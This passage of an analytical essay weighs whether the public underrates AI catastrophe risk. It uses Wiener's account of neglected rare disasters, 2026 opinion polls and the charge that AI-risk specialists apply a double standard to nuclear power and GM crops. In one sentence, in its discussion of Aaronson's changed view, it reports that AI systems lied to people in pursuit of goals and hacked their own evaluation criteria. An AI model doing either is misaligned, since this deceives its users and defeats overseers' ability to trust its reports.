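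The first premise is harder to support for AI. Researchers could compare ratings of handguns and nuclear power with annual deaths, but nobody can check a rating of human extinction that way. The specialists are also a small group, and many other AI experts disagree with them about catastrophe. The argument therefore depends more on the second premise. If there were good independent reasons to expect people to overlook this kind of danger, their calm should reassure us less.

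### Wiener's explanation of neglect

Jonathan Wiener, a Duke University law professor who worked on environmental policy under the first President Bush and President Clinton, has given the fullest account of such reasons. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) starts from the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource each gain by using more of it and together use it up. Societies can often solve this problem because they see it repeatedly and learn to cooperate, but they get no such practice with rare catastrophes. Wiener calls the resulting neglect the tragedy of the uncommons and attributes it to unavailability, mass numbing and underdeterrence.

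People tend to ignore a danger when they can't recall an example of it, which is the reverse of the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky's best evidence is that many people refuse flood insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily, and that those who live on flood plains seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Dams and levees can make this worse by preventing small floods. People then feel safe and build on the plain, and the rare large flood does so much damage that average yearly damage rises. Humanity may even have come close to extinction without remembering it. Yudkowsky mentions a volcanic eruption at Toba, in about 73,000 BCE, that may have left only a few thousand survivors, long before anyone could write it down.

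But rarity alone doesn't make people neglect a danger. People overestimate deaths from tornadoes, which are rare, and in the 1970s many thought a nuclear accident could kill far more people than any had so far. They could presumably imagine such a disaster because they knew about nuclear weapons. People can imagine an AI disaster too. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press, brought up *The Terminator*, a film "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. Unavailability therefore explains why people ignore supervolcanoes better than it explains why they would ignore AI.

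A vivid story can also make people too worried. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, business students about to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. Those asked about the flight home offered $17.19 on average, while those asked about the whole trip, which includes that flight, offered $7.44. Adding detail to a scenario makes it less probable but easier to picture. A specialist who describes an AI takeover step by step may make it seem more likely than it is.

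### Numbing and the size of a disaster

Mass numbing means that people's feelings barely increase with the number of victims. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds:

- To save 2,000 birds: $80
- To save 20,000 birds: $78
- To save 200,000 birds: $88

The same thing happens with human deaths. When researchers raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water by a factor of 600, people offered only about four times as much money to remove it. The usual explanation is that people picture a single victim, such as one exhausted bird covered in oil, and respond to that picture. *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (Arithmetic of Compassion, 2019) summarises another explanation from Bryan Walsh, who argues that people judge risks from emotional memories and nobody has an emotional memory of extinction.

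These experiments show that people don't adjust for scale, but not whether they care too little. Someone who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000 may be undervaluing the large number or overvaluing the small one. People also respond to frightening risks without much regard to how likely they are, as the experiments on arsenic and electric shocks found. If they ignore the number of deaths, they will underreact to the risk of an AI catastrophe, and if they ignore its low probability, they will overreact. We can't tell from the psychology alone which error is larger.

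### Weak incentives and waiting for others

Underdeterrence is a problem of incentives that can arise even when everyone judges the risk correctly. The law usually deters people from causing harm by making them pay for it afterwards, but nobody can be made to pay more than they have. If a company has assets of $50 billion and its product has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the company could pay for at most 0.5% of that damage.

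- Expected harm to everyone: 0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion
- Most the company can expect to pay: 0.01 × $50 billion = $0.5 billion

The company would bear at most a two-hundredth of the expected harm. It would pay nothing if the accident killed everyone, because no court would be left to fine it. Politicians also have little incentive to prevent disasters, because voters rarely thank them for one that didn't happen. Yudkowsky quotes the writer Nassim Taleb, who says that such prevention is "not easily perceived, measured, or rewarded".

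This is a strong argument for regulation, but it doesn't show that the public is too calm. The company would have the same weak incentive even if every voter estimated the danger correctly. A government that regulated the company for this reason might be doing what voters wanted.

Yudkowsky adds an explanation that Wiener's three causes leave out. People in a group look at one another to find out whether there is an emergency, and everyone sees the others looking calm. In an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke seeped under the door of a room. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported it. When three people who knew nothing of the experiment were in the room, someone reported the smoke only 38% of the time. If each of them had been as likely to report it as a person alone, someone would have done so about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). When a subject sat with two of the experimenters'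 assistants, who ignored the smoke, only 10% of subjects reported it.

This is an availability cascade in reverse, in which people take one another's calm as evidence of safety. The calm can end quickly, because the first few people to speak up change what everyone else sees. This explanation fits a public that ignored AI for years and then became worried within a few months, but it would fit a groundless panic equally well.

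Yudkowsky saw the risk in arguments like his own. He wrote that any true but unwelcome idea will resemble some psychological error, so critics should first show that their opponents have the facts wrong: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" Wiener's mechanisms could explain why people fear AI too little, if they do, but surveys are needed to establish whether they do.

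### The gap between the public and AI experts

Wiener writes that the public worries more than experts do about familiar and striking risks, but less about rare catastrophes. If AI follows the second pattern, experts should be more worried about it than the public is, a prediction that surveys can test.

AI experts are much less worried than the public. McClain and colleagues found that 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. More of the public was extremely or very concerned about job losses (56%, against 25% of experts) and about people losing contact with one another (57% against 37%). The two groups were about equally concerned about biased decisions and inaccurate information. However, experts were more likely than the public to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers (62% against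 33%). Theusch was closer to the experts, telling the Associated Press he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, found a similar gap with a different method. They asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate 15 of 71 short descriptions of things AI might do within ten years, from creating jobs to regarding humans as a threat. The experts rated these developments as more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. In judging whether a development was good overall, the public gave risks about half as much weight as benefits, while the experts gave them about a third as much.

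AI experts may fear AI too little. In the Pew survey by McClain and colleagues, 76% of them expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, and people who like a technology tend to think it is safe. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which people who learned about a technology's benefits then rated its risks lower, though they had learned nothing about the risks. He says he made this mistake himself when he first thought about future technologies. He expected the most from AI, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". If AI experts are making the same mistake, specialists have at least as much reason to complain about their colleagues as about the public.

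General concern about AI also differs from fear of extinction, so these surveys don't refute Wiener. His prediction may be right about AI-risk specialists, who study the catastrophes he had in mind. But then it would be almost true by definition, because people who think a catastrophe is unlikely seldom make a career of studying it.

The public has not become less worried since Pew's comparison. In August 2026, McClain and Park reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that about half of Americans were still more concerned than excited about AI, and that concern among young adults was rising. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of randomly chosen respondents and found more people negative than positive in every one. In Pew's survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% more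 excited, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

People can worry about AI in general and still fear an AI catastrophe too little. Saying they fear it too little could mean that they underestimate its likelihood, feel too little about it, worry about the wrong harms, or rank it too low among political issues. The evidence differs for each.

### How likely people think a catastrophe is

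Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned when asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" This included 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. The words "could potentially" make it easy to answer that one is concerned, since someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand might reasonably be somewhat concerned.

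Other polls asked more directly about likelihood. Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, and 17% said it was almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

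These answers can be put on roughly the same scale as the experts' estimates by assuming that the 27% who said "likely" meant a 50% chance and that everyone else meant zero.

- Average estimate: 0.27 × 0.50 = 0.135, or 13.5%

Both assumptions are on the low side if people use "likely" in its ordinary sense. Even so, the result falls within Hinton's range of 10% to 20%, and between the median (5%) and mean (16.2%) from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The comparison is loose because the questions covered different events and periods, and people who call extinction "likely" in a poll may not have a number in mind. The average also hides a lot of disagreement. Most voters did not say extinction was likely, and many of them may think the chance is tiny.

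Some of this concern may be a response to the news. The September polls came just after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown, and Quinnipiac's followed warnings about rogue AI agents. But many people were worried before then. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, although at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did. In 2025 YouGov found that this concern had risen since March.

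The increase since 2023 has been mostly among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The danger from AI doesn't depend on a person's politics, so the evidence alone is unlikely to explain why only liberals became more concerned. The split seems to fit Kahan's theory that people's fears follow their cultural commitments better than it fits the theory that the public can't imagine a catastrophe.

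The public as a whole doesn't seem to think an AI catastrophe is much less likely than AI researchers do. A specialist who thinks extinction is nearly certain if companies continue with current methods can still say that most people underestimate the risk, but would have to say the same of most AI experts. That claim would be only as reliable as the specialist's own estimate.

### How strongly people feel about it

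A person can think extinction fairly likely and feel almost nothing about it, as mass numbing predicts. Polls are poor at measuring how strongly people feel. The strongest answer Quinnipiac offered was "very concerned", which someone might choose for both extinction and a rise in the price of petrol.

The answers also vary a lot with the wording. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* asked whether people were concerned that any technology would end the human race, and 14% were very concerned and 26% somewhat concerned. AI is a technology, so anyone worried that AI will end humanity should be at least as worried about technology in general. Yet Quinnipiac found far more concern about AI alone. The polls used different samples at different times, and it takes less to threaten human survival than to end the human race. But the difference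 resembles the one between the flight home and the whole trip to Bangkok, where people worried more about the danger they could picture.

Concern about AI also differs by party. In an Economist/YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

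It's also unclear how strongly people ought to feel. Nobody can feel a hundred million times worse about a hundred million deaths than about one, and people who tried might be less able to do anything useful. Expected harm is a standard for how much effort to put into reducing a risk, and a government can meet that standard without anyone being frightened. People may feel too little, but polls can't establish that, and it matters for policy mainly if weak feelings lead people to demand too little action.

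### Whether people worry about the wrong harms

Specialists might instead say that people worry about AI for the wrong reasons. There is good evidence that most people worry more about other harms than the ones specialists stress. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. In YouGov's poll on technology in general, 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy, roughly double the share who were concerned about the end of the human race.

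But people can worry more about one harm and still worry about another. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac's question made respondents choose, so someone very worried about both would have been counted in only one group. People who use AI to attack others could also cause a catastrophe, and someone worried about an engineered pandemic would presumably have chosen human misuse.

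Critics of AI-risk specialists have argued that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in three experiments with more than 10,000 participants, published in 2025. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about it but did not reduce concern about present harms.

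The critics therefore seem to be wrong about distraction, at least over the few minutes of an online experiment. The result is also mildly encouraging for specialists who want to talk about extinction directly, although people who report more concern after reading a headline may not vote differently. It also makes the "wrong harms" complaint less serious, because it suggests that worrying about their jobs doesn't make people worry less about extinction.

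Expert opinion also gives little support for calling these the wrong harms to worry about. AI experts were as concerned about inaccurate information as the public was, and few of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed named extinction as their greatest worry. Someone can still argue that catastrophe deserves more attention than other harms because so many lives are at stake, but that is an argument about priorities.

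### How high AI ranks among political issues

The evidence that people give AI a low priority is much stronger. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Although 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, more than nine in ten of them (25% of all voters) left it out of their top two.

The poll predates the September warnings, and AI's rank may have risen since. But at the end of October, Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities. The Associated Press noted that data centres had become prominent in some major races, but people can oppose a data centre for its electricity and water use without thinking about extinction.

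Some voters who may seem irrational for expecting extinction but voting on healthcare probably didn't mean what they told the pollster, or had never considered the matter before being asked. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change fast. He compares it with abortion, where polls did not show how much voters would punish Republicans until the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Wiener similarly argues that the best reason to act early against rare catastrophes is that people cannot learn from them afterwards. Voters who wait for an AI catastrophe before giving the risk priority may therefore wait too long. They might learn in time from smaller incidents, but only if these happen first and resemble the larger danger.

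But a low ranking can be reasonable too. Voters may give priority to issues that their vote could affect, and many doubt that it could make a difference on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026 by AP-NORC, a polling partnership of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39% trusted neither. Theusch said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A person who feels this way may be very worried about AI and still choose a candidate because of healthcare.

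People can also rank an issue low and still want action on it. In the AP-NORC survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac found that 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Large majorities thus support restrictions that many specialists want. Their support may be weaker than these figures suggest, since people give up nothing by endorsing a rule in a poll, but Quinnipiac's question did at least include a drawback.

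The remaining complaint is therefore narrower than the one specialists usually make. Many people expect a catastrophe and want the government to act, but they don't press for it, and politicians have little reason to fear losing their votes. This fits the argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that salience drives policy. An official who imposed safety standards on AI companies in 2026 would have had the support of most of the public but would have been overriding President Trump, who has dismissed warnings about extinction and resisted a slowdown, partly because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

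Stricter measures have less support. Public First found that 48% wanted to pause development because AI was already good enough, and 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News reported that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what companies should do, only 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. A government that banned such systems indefinitely would need a reason that most voters had not yet accepted.

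## The charge of a double standard

Some of the specialists who want voters to accept such a reason also think people should stop worrying about nuclear power. Their critics call this a double standard. On reactors, the critics say, the specialists tell people to look at the evidence, but on AI they ask people to fear something for which there is much less evidence. In full, the charge has four premises:

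- Many AI-risk specialists side with experts against public fear of nuclear power and GM crops.
- Their grounds are that the measured harm is small, that experts agree, and that people should distrust speculation about worst cases.
- The case for fearing an AI catastrophe lacks these grounds. Nobody has measured deaths from one, experts disagree about it, and the argument depends on a worst case.
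- No difference between the technologies, independent of the conclusion the specialists want, justifies changing the standard.

If all four are true, the specialists must fear AI less, fear reactors and GM crops more, or find a better reason to trust them.

Measured harm is a better reason for trusting reactors now than it was in the 1970s. The Reactor Safety Study had to rely on a model because the worst accident it described had never happened. Anyone who thinks experts were right to reassure the public in 1975 accepts some estimates of disasters that have never occurred, and it would be odd to accept them only when they are low.

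### Aaronson's comparison with anti-nuclear activists

In his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, compared people who wanted to shut AI down with the opponents of nuclear power. He recalled that the anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and 1980s felt sure they were saving the world. He argued that their certainty was "as misplaced as it's possible to be", because they made nuclear power slow and expensive to build and so forced countries to burn more fossil fuel.

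Aaronson was warning against certainty, which is a narrower complaint than inconsistency. He concluded that he should not accept anyone's detailed forecast about AI, whether it ended in utopia or extinction. A specialist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% isn't claiming certainty, so the comparison barely weakens that view. It weakens Yudkowsky's view more, and equally the view of anyone who is sure that AI is safe.

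He also suggested a standard of proof. Until ChatGPT caused some concrete harm equal to at least 0.001% of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters, he thought curiosity should outweigh fear. This threshold is lower than it looks. At the 50,000 American road deaths a year that Slovic used in his study, the share for cars would be half a death:

- 50,000 × 0.00001 = 0.5 deaths a year

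A single death a year would therefore cross it. The bigger problem is that waiting for concrete harm works only for dangers that start small, and a danger that could cause extinction might not start small.

About two weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson estimated a roughly 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 160 million deaths. He still favoured going ahead "with extreme caution", because he thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. He therefore weighed the danger against an equally speculative benefit rather than dismissing it as speculation.

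By 2025 Aaronson had changed his view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his response to the book of that name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he was still much less confident of doom than they were, and he suspected that an AI trying to cover the earth with self-replicating machines would run into practical obstacles. But by then AI systems had lied to people in pursuit of a goal and hacked their own evaluation criteria, and companies had dropped safety commitments as they raced one another. He concluded that governments should be more cautious about AI, and that citizens should press them to be if they refused.

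Aaronson could change his position on AI without giving up what he had said about nuclear power, because he had objected to confidence without evidence and some evidence had since appeared. That evidence was of misbehaviour rather than deaths, so it would not satisfy a critic who insists on measured harm.

### Panics and failed prophecies

Brian Chau makes the charge more bluntly in *The Enemies of Progress*, published in From the New World. He lists nuclear energy and GM crops among the "false and baseless moral panics" of the past, and calls people who want to slow or stop AI research a "dangerous fringe". In one passage he attacks well-funded activists who would destroy a young science over hypothetical doomsday scenarios. He lets the reader assume he means AI, then reveals that he is talking about the anti-nuclear movement.

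But the passage only shows that the two campaigns sound alike. Chau thinks that people who let their imaginations run wild end up in fear and panic "regardless of the underlying technology". If so, their panic isn't evidence of whether a particular technology is dangerous. Chau also makes an alarming forecast himself, that slowing AI research would kill hundreds of thousands of Americans, if not millions. He supports it only with historical precedent, and nobody has measured those deaths either.

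In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) concentrate on how people talk about AI. They define a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. Its signs include quasi-religious language, allusions to films like *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and a tendency to ignore trade-offs. They also suggest that some groups make a business of raising the alarm, and that some companies advertise the power of their products by describing how frightening they are. Their examples include Yudkowsky, the heads of several AI companies, and the AI pioneers Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

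They accept that a technology can pose real threats even if people are panicking about it, so calling something a technopanic does not show that people fear it too much. Most of their signs of a technopanic would also appear if the danger were real, since anyone who sincerely expected extinction would probably use apocalyptic language and ask for drastic controls. Ignoring trade-offs is better evidence of bad reasoning, but that charge does not fit Yudkowsky very well. They quote him as writing that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to stop large AI training runs. Most people would reject that trade-off, but he states it openly. Marketing may explain why a chief executive talks about extinction, but it is a poor explanation for the warnings of Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely.

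Other critics point to past predictions of catastrophe that failed. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Yudkowsky to Paul Ehrlich, the biologist whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor gives a longer list of feared catastrophes, including aerial bombing, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, resource depletion and global warming. Civilisation has survived all of them so far, and he thinks the demand for such stories far exceeds the number of real apocalypses.

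This record is weaker evidence than it seems. It could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Some of the dangers shrank because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor notes that most wealthy countries required pollution controls in the 1970s, and that substitutes have replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Someone can also be wrong about the end of civilisation but right to expect a disaster. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told the British parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. It didn't, but bombers destroyed large parts of Dresden and Tokyo.

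Landau-Taylor agrees that each forecast should be judged on its merits. His better objection is that forecasters tend to show that a catastrophe is possible in principle and then assume, with little argument, that it will happen soon. It is fair to ask AI-risk specialists to support any claim that a catastrophe will happen soon, and whether they can do so doesn't depend on what they think about reactors.

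### Replies to the charge

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge in *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They support nuclear energy, along with less popular causes such as cryonics and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They would let informed customers risk their own lives on a dangerous invention. They even approve of London's coal-powered industrialisation, although the smoke gave many bystanders lung cancer. They treat AI differently because, they argue, its developers are gambling with "the entire human species", in an immature field and at awful odds.

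The argument about scope challenges the premise that no independent difference separates nuclear power from AI. The coal example instead challenges the premise about the specialists' grounds. People who accept bystanders' deaths for the sake of industrialisation think a society can reasonably accept even a large harm if it is limited and the benefits are larger, so their view does not depend on the measured harm being small.

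The reply also depends on how likely extinction is. If scope alone were enough, any story about extinction would justify a ban, however unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to defend their claim that the odds are awful, which many AI experts dispute. Scope would presumably separate AI from GM crops as well, but Yudkowsky and Soares leave GM crops off their list of technologies they support, so they are better examples of the charge's first premise for nuclear power than for GM food.

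Scott Alexander gave Aaronson a similar reply on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He thinks that technology is usually a great bet, but that nobody should stake everything on one bet, even a great one. One of his readers objected that the opponents of nuclear power "probably put similar odds" on disaster. The reader wrote that to distinguish his case from theirs, Alexander would have to show that they were wrong for reasons that were clear at the time and that don't apply to AI. Otherwise, the reader argued, Alexander had only a gut feeling that AI was different.

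The reader is right about what Alexander has to show, but probably wrong about the odds. In the 1976 research, more than 60% of lay respondents expected no more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power even in a disastrous year, so most people who feared reactors apparently did not expect extinction. But some activists feared that reactors would help spread nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war would be much closer in scope to what the specialists fear from AI.

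In his newsletter Slow Boring, the journalist Matthew Yglesias argues against judging technology as a whole, in response to *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Yglesias agrees that technology has done more than almost anything else to improve human life, but says this doesn't make every new technology good, citing better methods for making fentanyl. He thinks anti-nuclear activists drastically overstated the dangers of reactors and waste, but that these dangers are real and warrant some regulation.

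Yglesias's argument also bears on the premise that no independent difference separates the cases. If technologies should be judged separately, specialists don't have to presume that AI is safe and then justify an exception. They need evidence about AI itself, because evidence about reactors only supports conclusions about reactors. This does not show that AI is dangerous, and Yglesias says he isn't qualified to judge whether companies are close to building superintelligence.

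One of Yglesias's readers replied that techno-optimists agree that not all progress is good, but think activists and officials are bad at deciding which progress to allow. This version of the charge is harder to answer, because the same kind of official might regulate reactors and AI equally badly. But this argument would count against fentanyl controls, which Yglesias expects most techno-optimists to accept.

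### People, movements and principles

Critics who allege a double standard may mean that a person is inconsistent, that people within a movement disagree, or that a principle leads to contradictory conclusions. Only the third would refute the argument for overriding the public on AI.

If a specialist dismisses fear of reactors because they have killed few people, and then says that the absence of deaths from AI proves nothing, that specialist needs to explain why the death toll matters in one case but not the other. Someone else may be able to make the same case for restricting AI without contradiction. It is also consistent to change one's mind when the evidence changes, as Aaronson did.

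Disagreement within a movement is even less of a problem. In 2023 Aaronson noticed that two camps who generally despised each other both wanted to keep generative AI from the public. One thought it was dangerous because it worked so well, and the other thought it was a defective product but still terrifying. Nobody could sensibly hold both views, but different people held them. When an open letter called for a six-month pause that March, *Quips are what I've got* (Aaronson, 2023) asked that any shutdown be "for a coherent reason". It is reasonable to expect that of a single argument, but the people who sign a letter may all have different reasons.

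Members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, also disagree with one another. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett disagrees with most of them about slowing AI, which he says has become a "sacred" value for much of the community, but he still counts himself an effective altruist. A critic can't accuse the movement of a double standard by combining one member's praise for nuclear power with another's wish to slow AI.

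A principle is suspect if people can reach the conclusions they want only by applying it to one case and ignoring it in another. A rule that governments should act on measured harm and disregard worst cases supports building reactors, but under the same rule governments would ignore the risk of an AI catastrophe until one had happened. If they instead guarded against the worst case anyone could describe, they would restrict AI, but they would also have to side with the people who feared reactors. Experts who want to overrule the public on both risks need a rule that covers both, and they have to accept what it implies for other risks. If they can't find one, their argument does apply a double standard, although AI might still be dangerous.

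### What makes a difference relevant

A difference between two cases is relevant only if someone could defend its relevance before knowing which side it favours. People can test the difference by stating it as a rule that names no technology and applying that rule to an unrelated case, such as radon.

Another of Alexander's readers wrote that the key differences between nuclear power and AI are speed and visibility. People can watch a reactor being built and have time to understand and fight it, but they can't do this with an algorithm. The general rule would be to give more weight to public caution when a technology spreads quickly and out of sight. This seems sensible, because people can't correct a mistake they haven't noticed.

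But GM crops also spread without most Americans noticing, and shoppers can't recognise GM maize by looking at it. Specialists who use visibility to distinguish AI from reactors should therefore give more weight to public fear of GM food, or explain what compensates for the lack of visibility, such as years of safety testing before a crop reaches the market. If they ignore visibility for GM crops without explaining why, they probably chose that criterion because it gave the result they wanted.

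Scope does better on this test, because most people would agree, even if they had never heard of AI, that gambling with everyone's life needs a stronger justification than gambling with one's own. But the rule still needs limits. A third reader asked whether physicists should have stopped looking for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider in case the experiments destroyed the universe. Anyone who would have let them continue has to say what evidence made the collider acceptable, and then ask for evidence of the same quality about AI.

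### The mirror charge

Critics of the specialists can face the same charge in reverse. Some people demand deference to experts on GM food but dismiss expert warnings about AI. The premises of this mirror charge are:

- Some defenders of new technology say the public should accept the experts' view that GM food is safe.
- Their ground is that experts understand the subject and most of the public does not.
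- Some of the people who best understand AI warn that it could cause a catastrophe.
- No independent difference justifies deferring to one group of experts and dismissing the other.

A reader of Chau's essay made part of this case by pointing out that the "dangerous fringe" he describes includes pioneers of AI research and people who run AI companies.

The natural reply is that experts largely agree about GM food and disagree about AI. This difference is a good reason not to defer to Hinton, but it is not a good reason to call his warning baseless. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5%. If the median crop scientist gave the same estimate for GM food, few people would call public fear of it a moral panic.

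Critics who question the specialists' motives face a similar difficulty. If a financial interest discredits a warning, it should also discredit a reassurance, and companies profit from selling GM seeds and building reactors. Lindberg wrote his defence of nuclear power for an industry body. A critic who checks his evidence rather than dismissing him for this should also check Hinton's.

The mirror charge doesn't apply to everyone who rejects the warnings. Chau can reject Hinton's view without contradicting himself, because he relies more on his reading of history than on deference to experts. The charge does apply to some AI-risk specialists. Those who say the public should accept what most experts think about GM crops need a reason for not accepting what most AI experts think about AI.

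### Data centres and water

A similar dispute has arisen within AI. Some commentators say the public worries too much about how much water data centres use and too little about catastrophe. Andy Masley, in *The AI Water Issue Is Fake*, has made the most detailed case about the water. Americans consume about 132 billion gallons of fresh water a day. In 2023 data centres accounted for about 0.2% of this, mostly at the power plants that supplied their electricity. The buildings themselves used about 50 million gallons a day, and Masley attributes roughly a fifth of that to AI:

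- All data centres, on site: 50 million ÷ 132 billion = 0.04%
- AI alone, on site: 0.04% ÷ 5 = 0.008%

If AI's energy use grows tenfold by 2030, as one forecast suggests, its on-site share would reach 0.08%, about a twentieth of what US golf courses use now.

Masley thinks people get this wrong because they compare a data centre's water use with their own use at home instead of with other industries' use, and because they forget how many people share a data centre. Experienced writers make mistakes too. A book by the journalist Karen Hao included a claim that a data centre near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. Undark (2025) reports that the figure was apparently a thousand times too high because of a misunderstanding about units, and that Hao thanked Masley for pointing out the error.

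A national percentage can't rule out a local shortage, and Masley makes some exceptions. He found that a Meta data centre had contributed to higher water costs in Newton County, Georgia, and that building work had damaged groundwater in a few places. *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), a podcast interview, also covers air pollution from one of Elon Musk's data centres and constant noise from a data centre in Virginia, both of which Masley considers serious. But he regards the wider reaction to data centres as a moral panic, the same term that Chau uses for fear of reactors. He wants ecologists, economists and city officials to debate new data centres, "not everyday voters shouting down local meetings with misleading statistics". That goes further than persuading people, because it would reduce their influence over the decision.

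Masley has led an effective altruism organisation in Washington, and many people in that movement worry about AI catastrophe, but his figures on water don't depend on any view about catastrophe. Someone who accepts the figures can consistently dismiss the worry about water and say that the public underrates catastrophe, if they dismiss the worry because the likely harm is small. They can't hold both views if their reason is that nobody should restrict a technology until it has done measurable harm, because they would then have to dismiss catastrophe as well.

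Both views would also hold if their estimates were fairly far off. If Masley's figure for 2030 were ten times too low, AI would still use less than 1% of the country's fresh water on site. If a specialist's 10% chance of extinction were ten times too high, the chance would still be 1%, which means 80 million expected deaths. But water meters limit how wrong Masley can be, and nothing comparable limits the error in a probability of extinction. A sceptic might put the true chance at one in ten million, which would bring the expected harm down to 800 deaths.

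Masley told Bateman that his research had made him more willing to defer to expert consensus where it exists, and more wary of people who imagine one where there may be none. Commentators who follow the same rule can't tell the public to accept what "the experts" say about extinction, because the experts disagree. They would have to argue that the danger is real, as Masley argues from the figures on water.

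## Correcting the public's errors while respecting its values

Sunstein thinks a democratic government should respond to people's values but may disregard their mistakes of fact. This rule could apply to reactors, GM crops and AI alike. Suppose residents want a factory closed because they believe its smoke causes cancer. If the smoke is harmless, officials can keep the factory open. But if the residents know it is harmless and object to the smell, officials should take the objection seriously, because experts can't correct people about whether a smell bothers them.

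The rule doesn't distinguish between too much fear and too little, and both examples in Sunstein's *Misfearing* involve too little. In one, people believe that a risk of 1 in 500 is only 1 in 500,000. If ten million people faced it, they would expect 20 deaths, but 20,000 of them would die. The other is a speed limit, which people may oppose because they underestimate the danger of driving fast. Sunstein wrote that it is "hardly undemocratic" for officials to ignore errors like these. Kahan later quoted the passage for the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values shape beliefs about risk.

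When people demand a policy, they are usually expressing both their beliefs about the facts and their values. Someone who wants a reactor closed may overestimate the chance of an accident, or may know the chance and mind it more than officials do. To correct errors while respecting values, officials have to work out what people would want if they had the facts right. If people would still want the reactor closed, officials can't use the public's mistake as a reason to overrule them.

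Sunstein would use cost-benefit analysis to find out. Analysts take the best scientific estimate of a risk and value it by what people pay to avoid similar risks, or accept in return for bearing them. If workers want an extra $900 a year to take a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death, for example, the value of preventing one death is about $9 million:

- $900 × 10,000 workers = $9 million for one expected death

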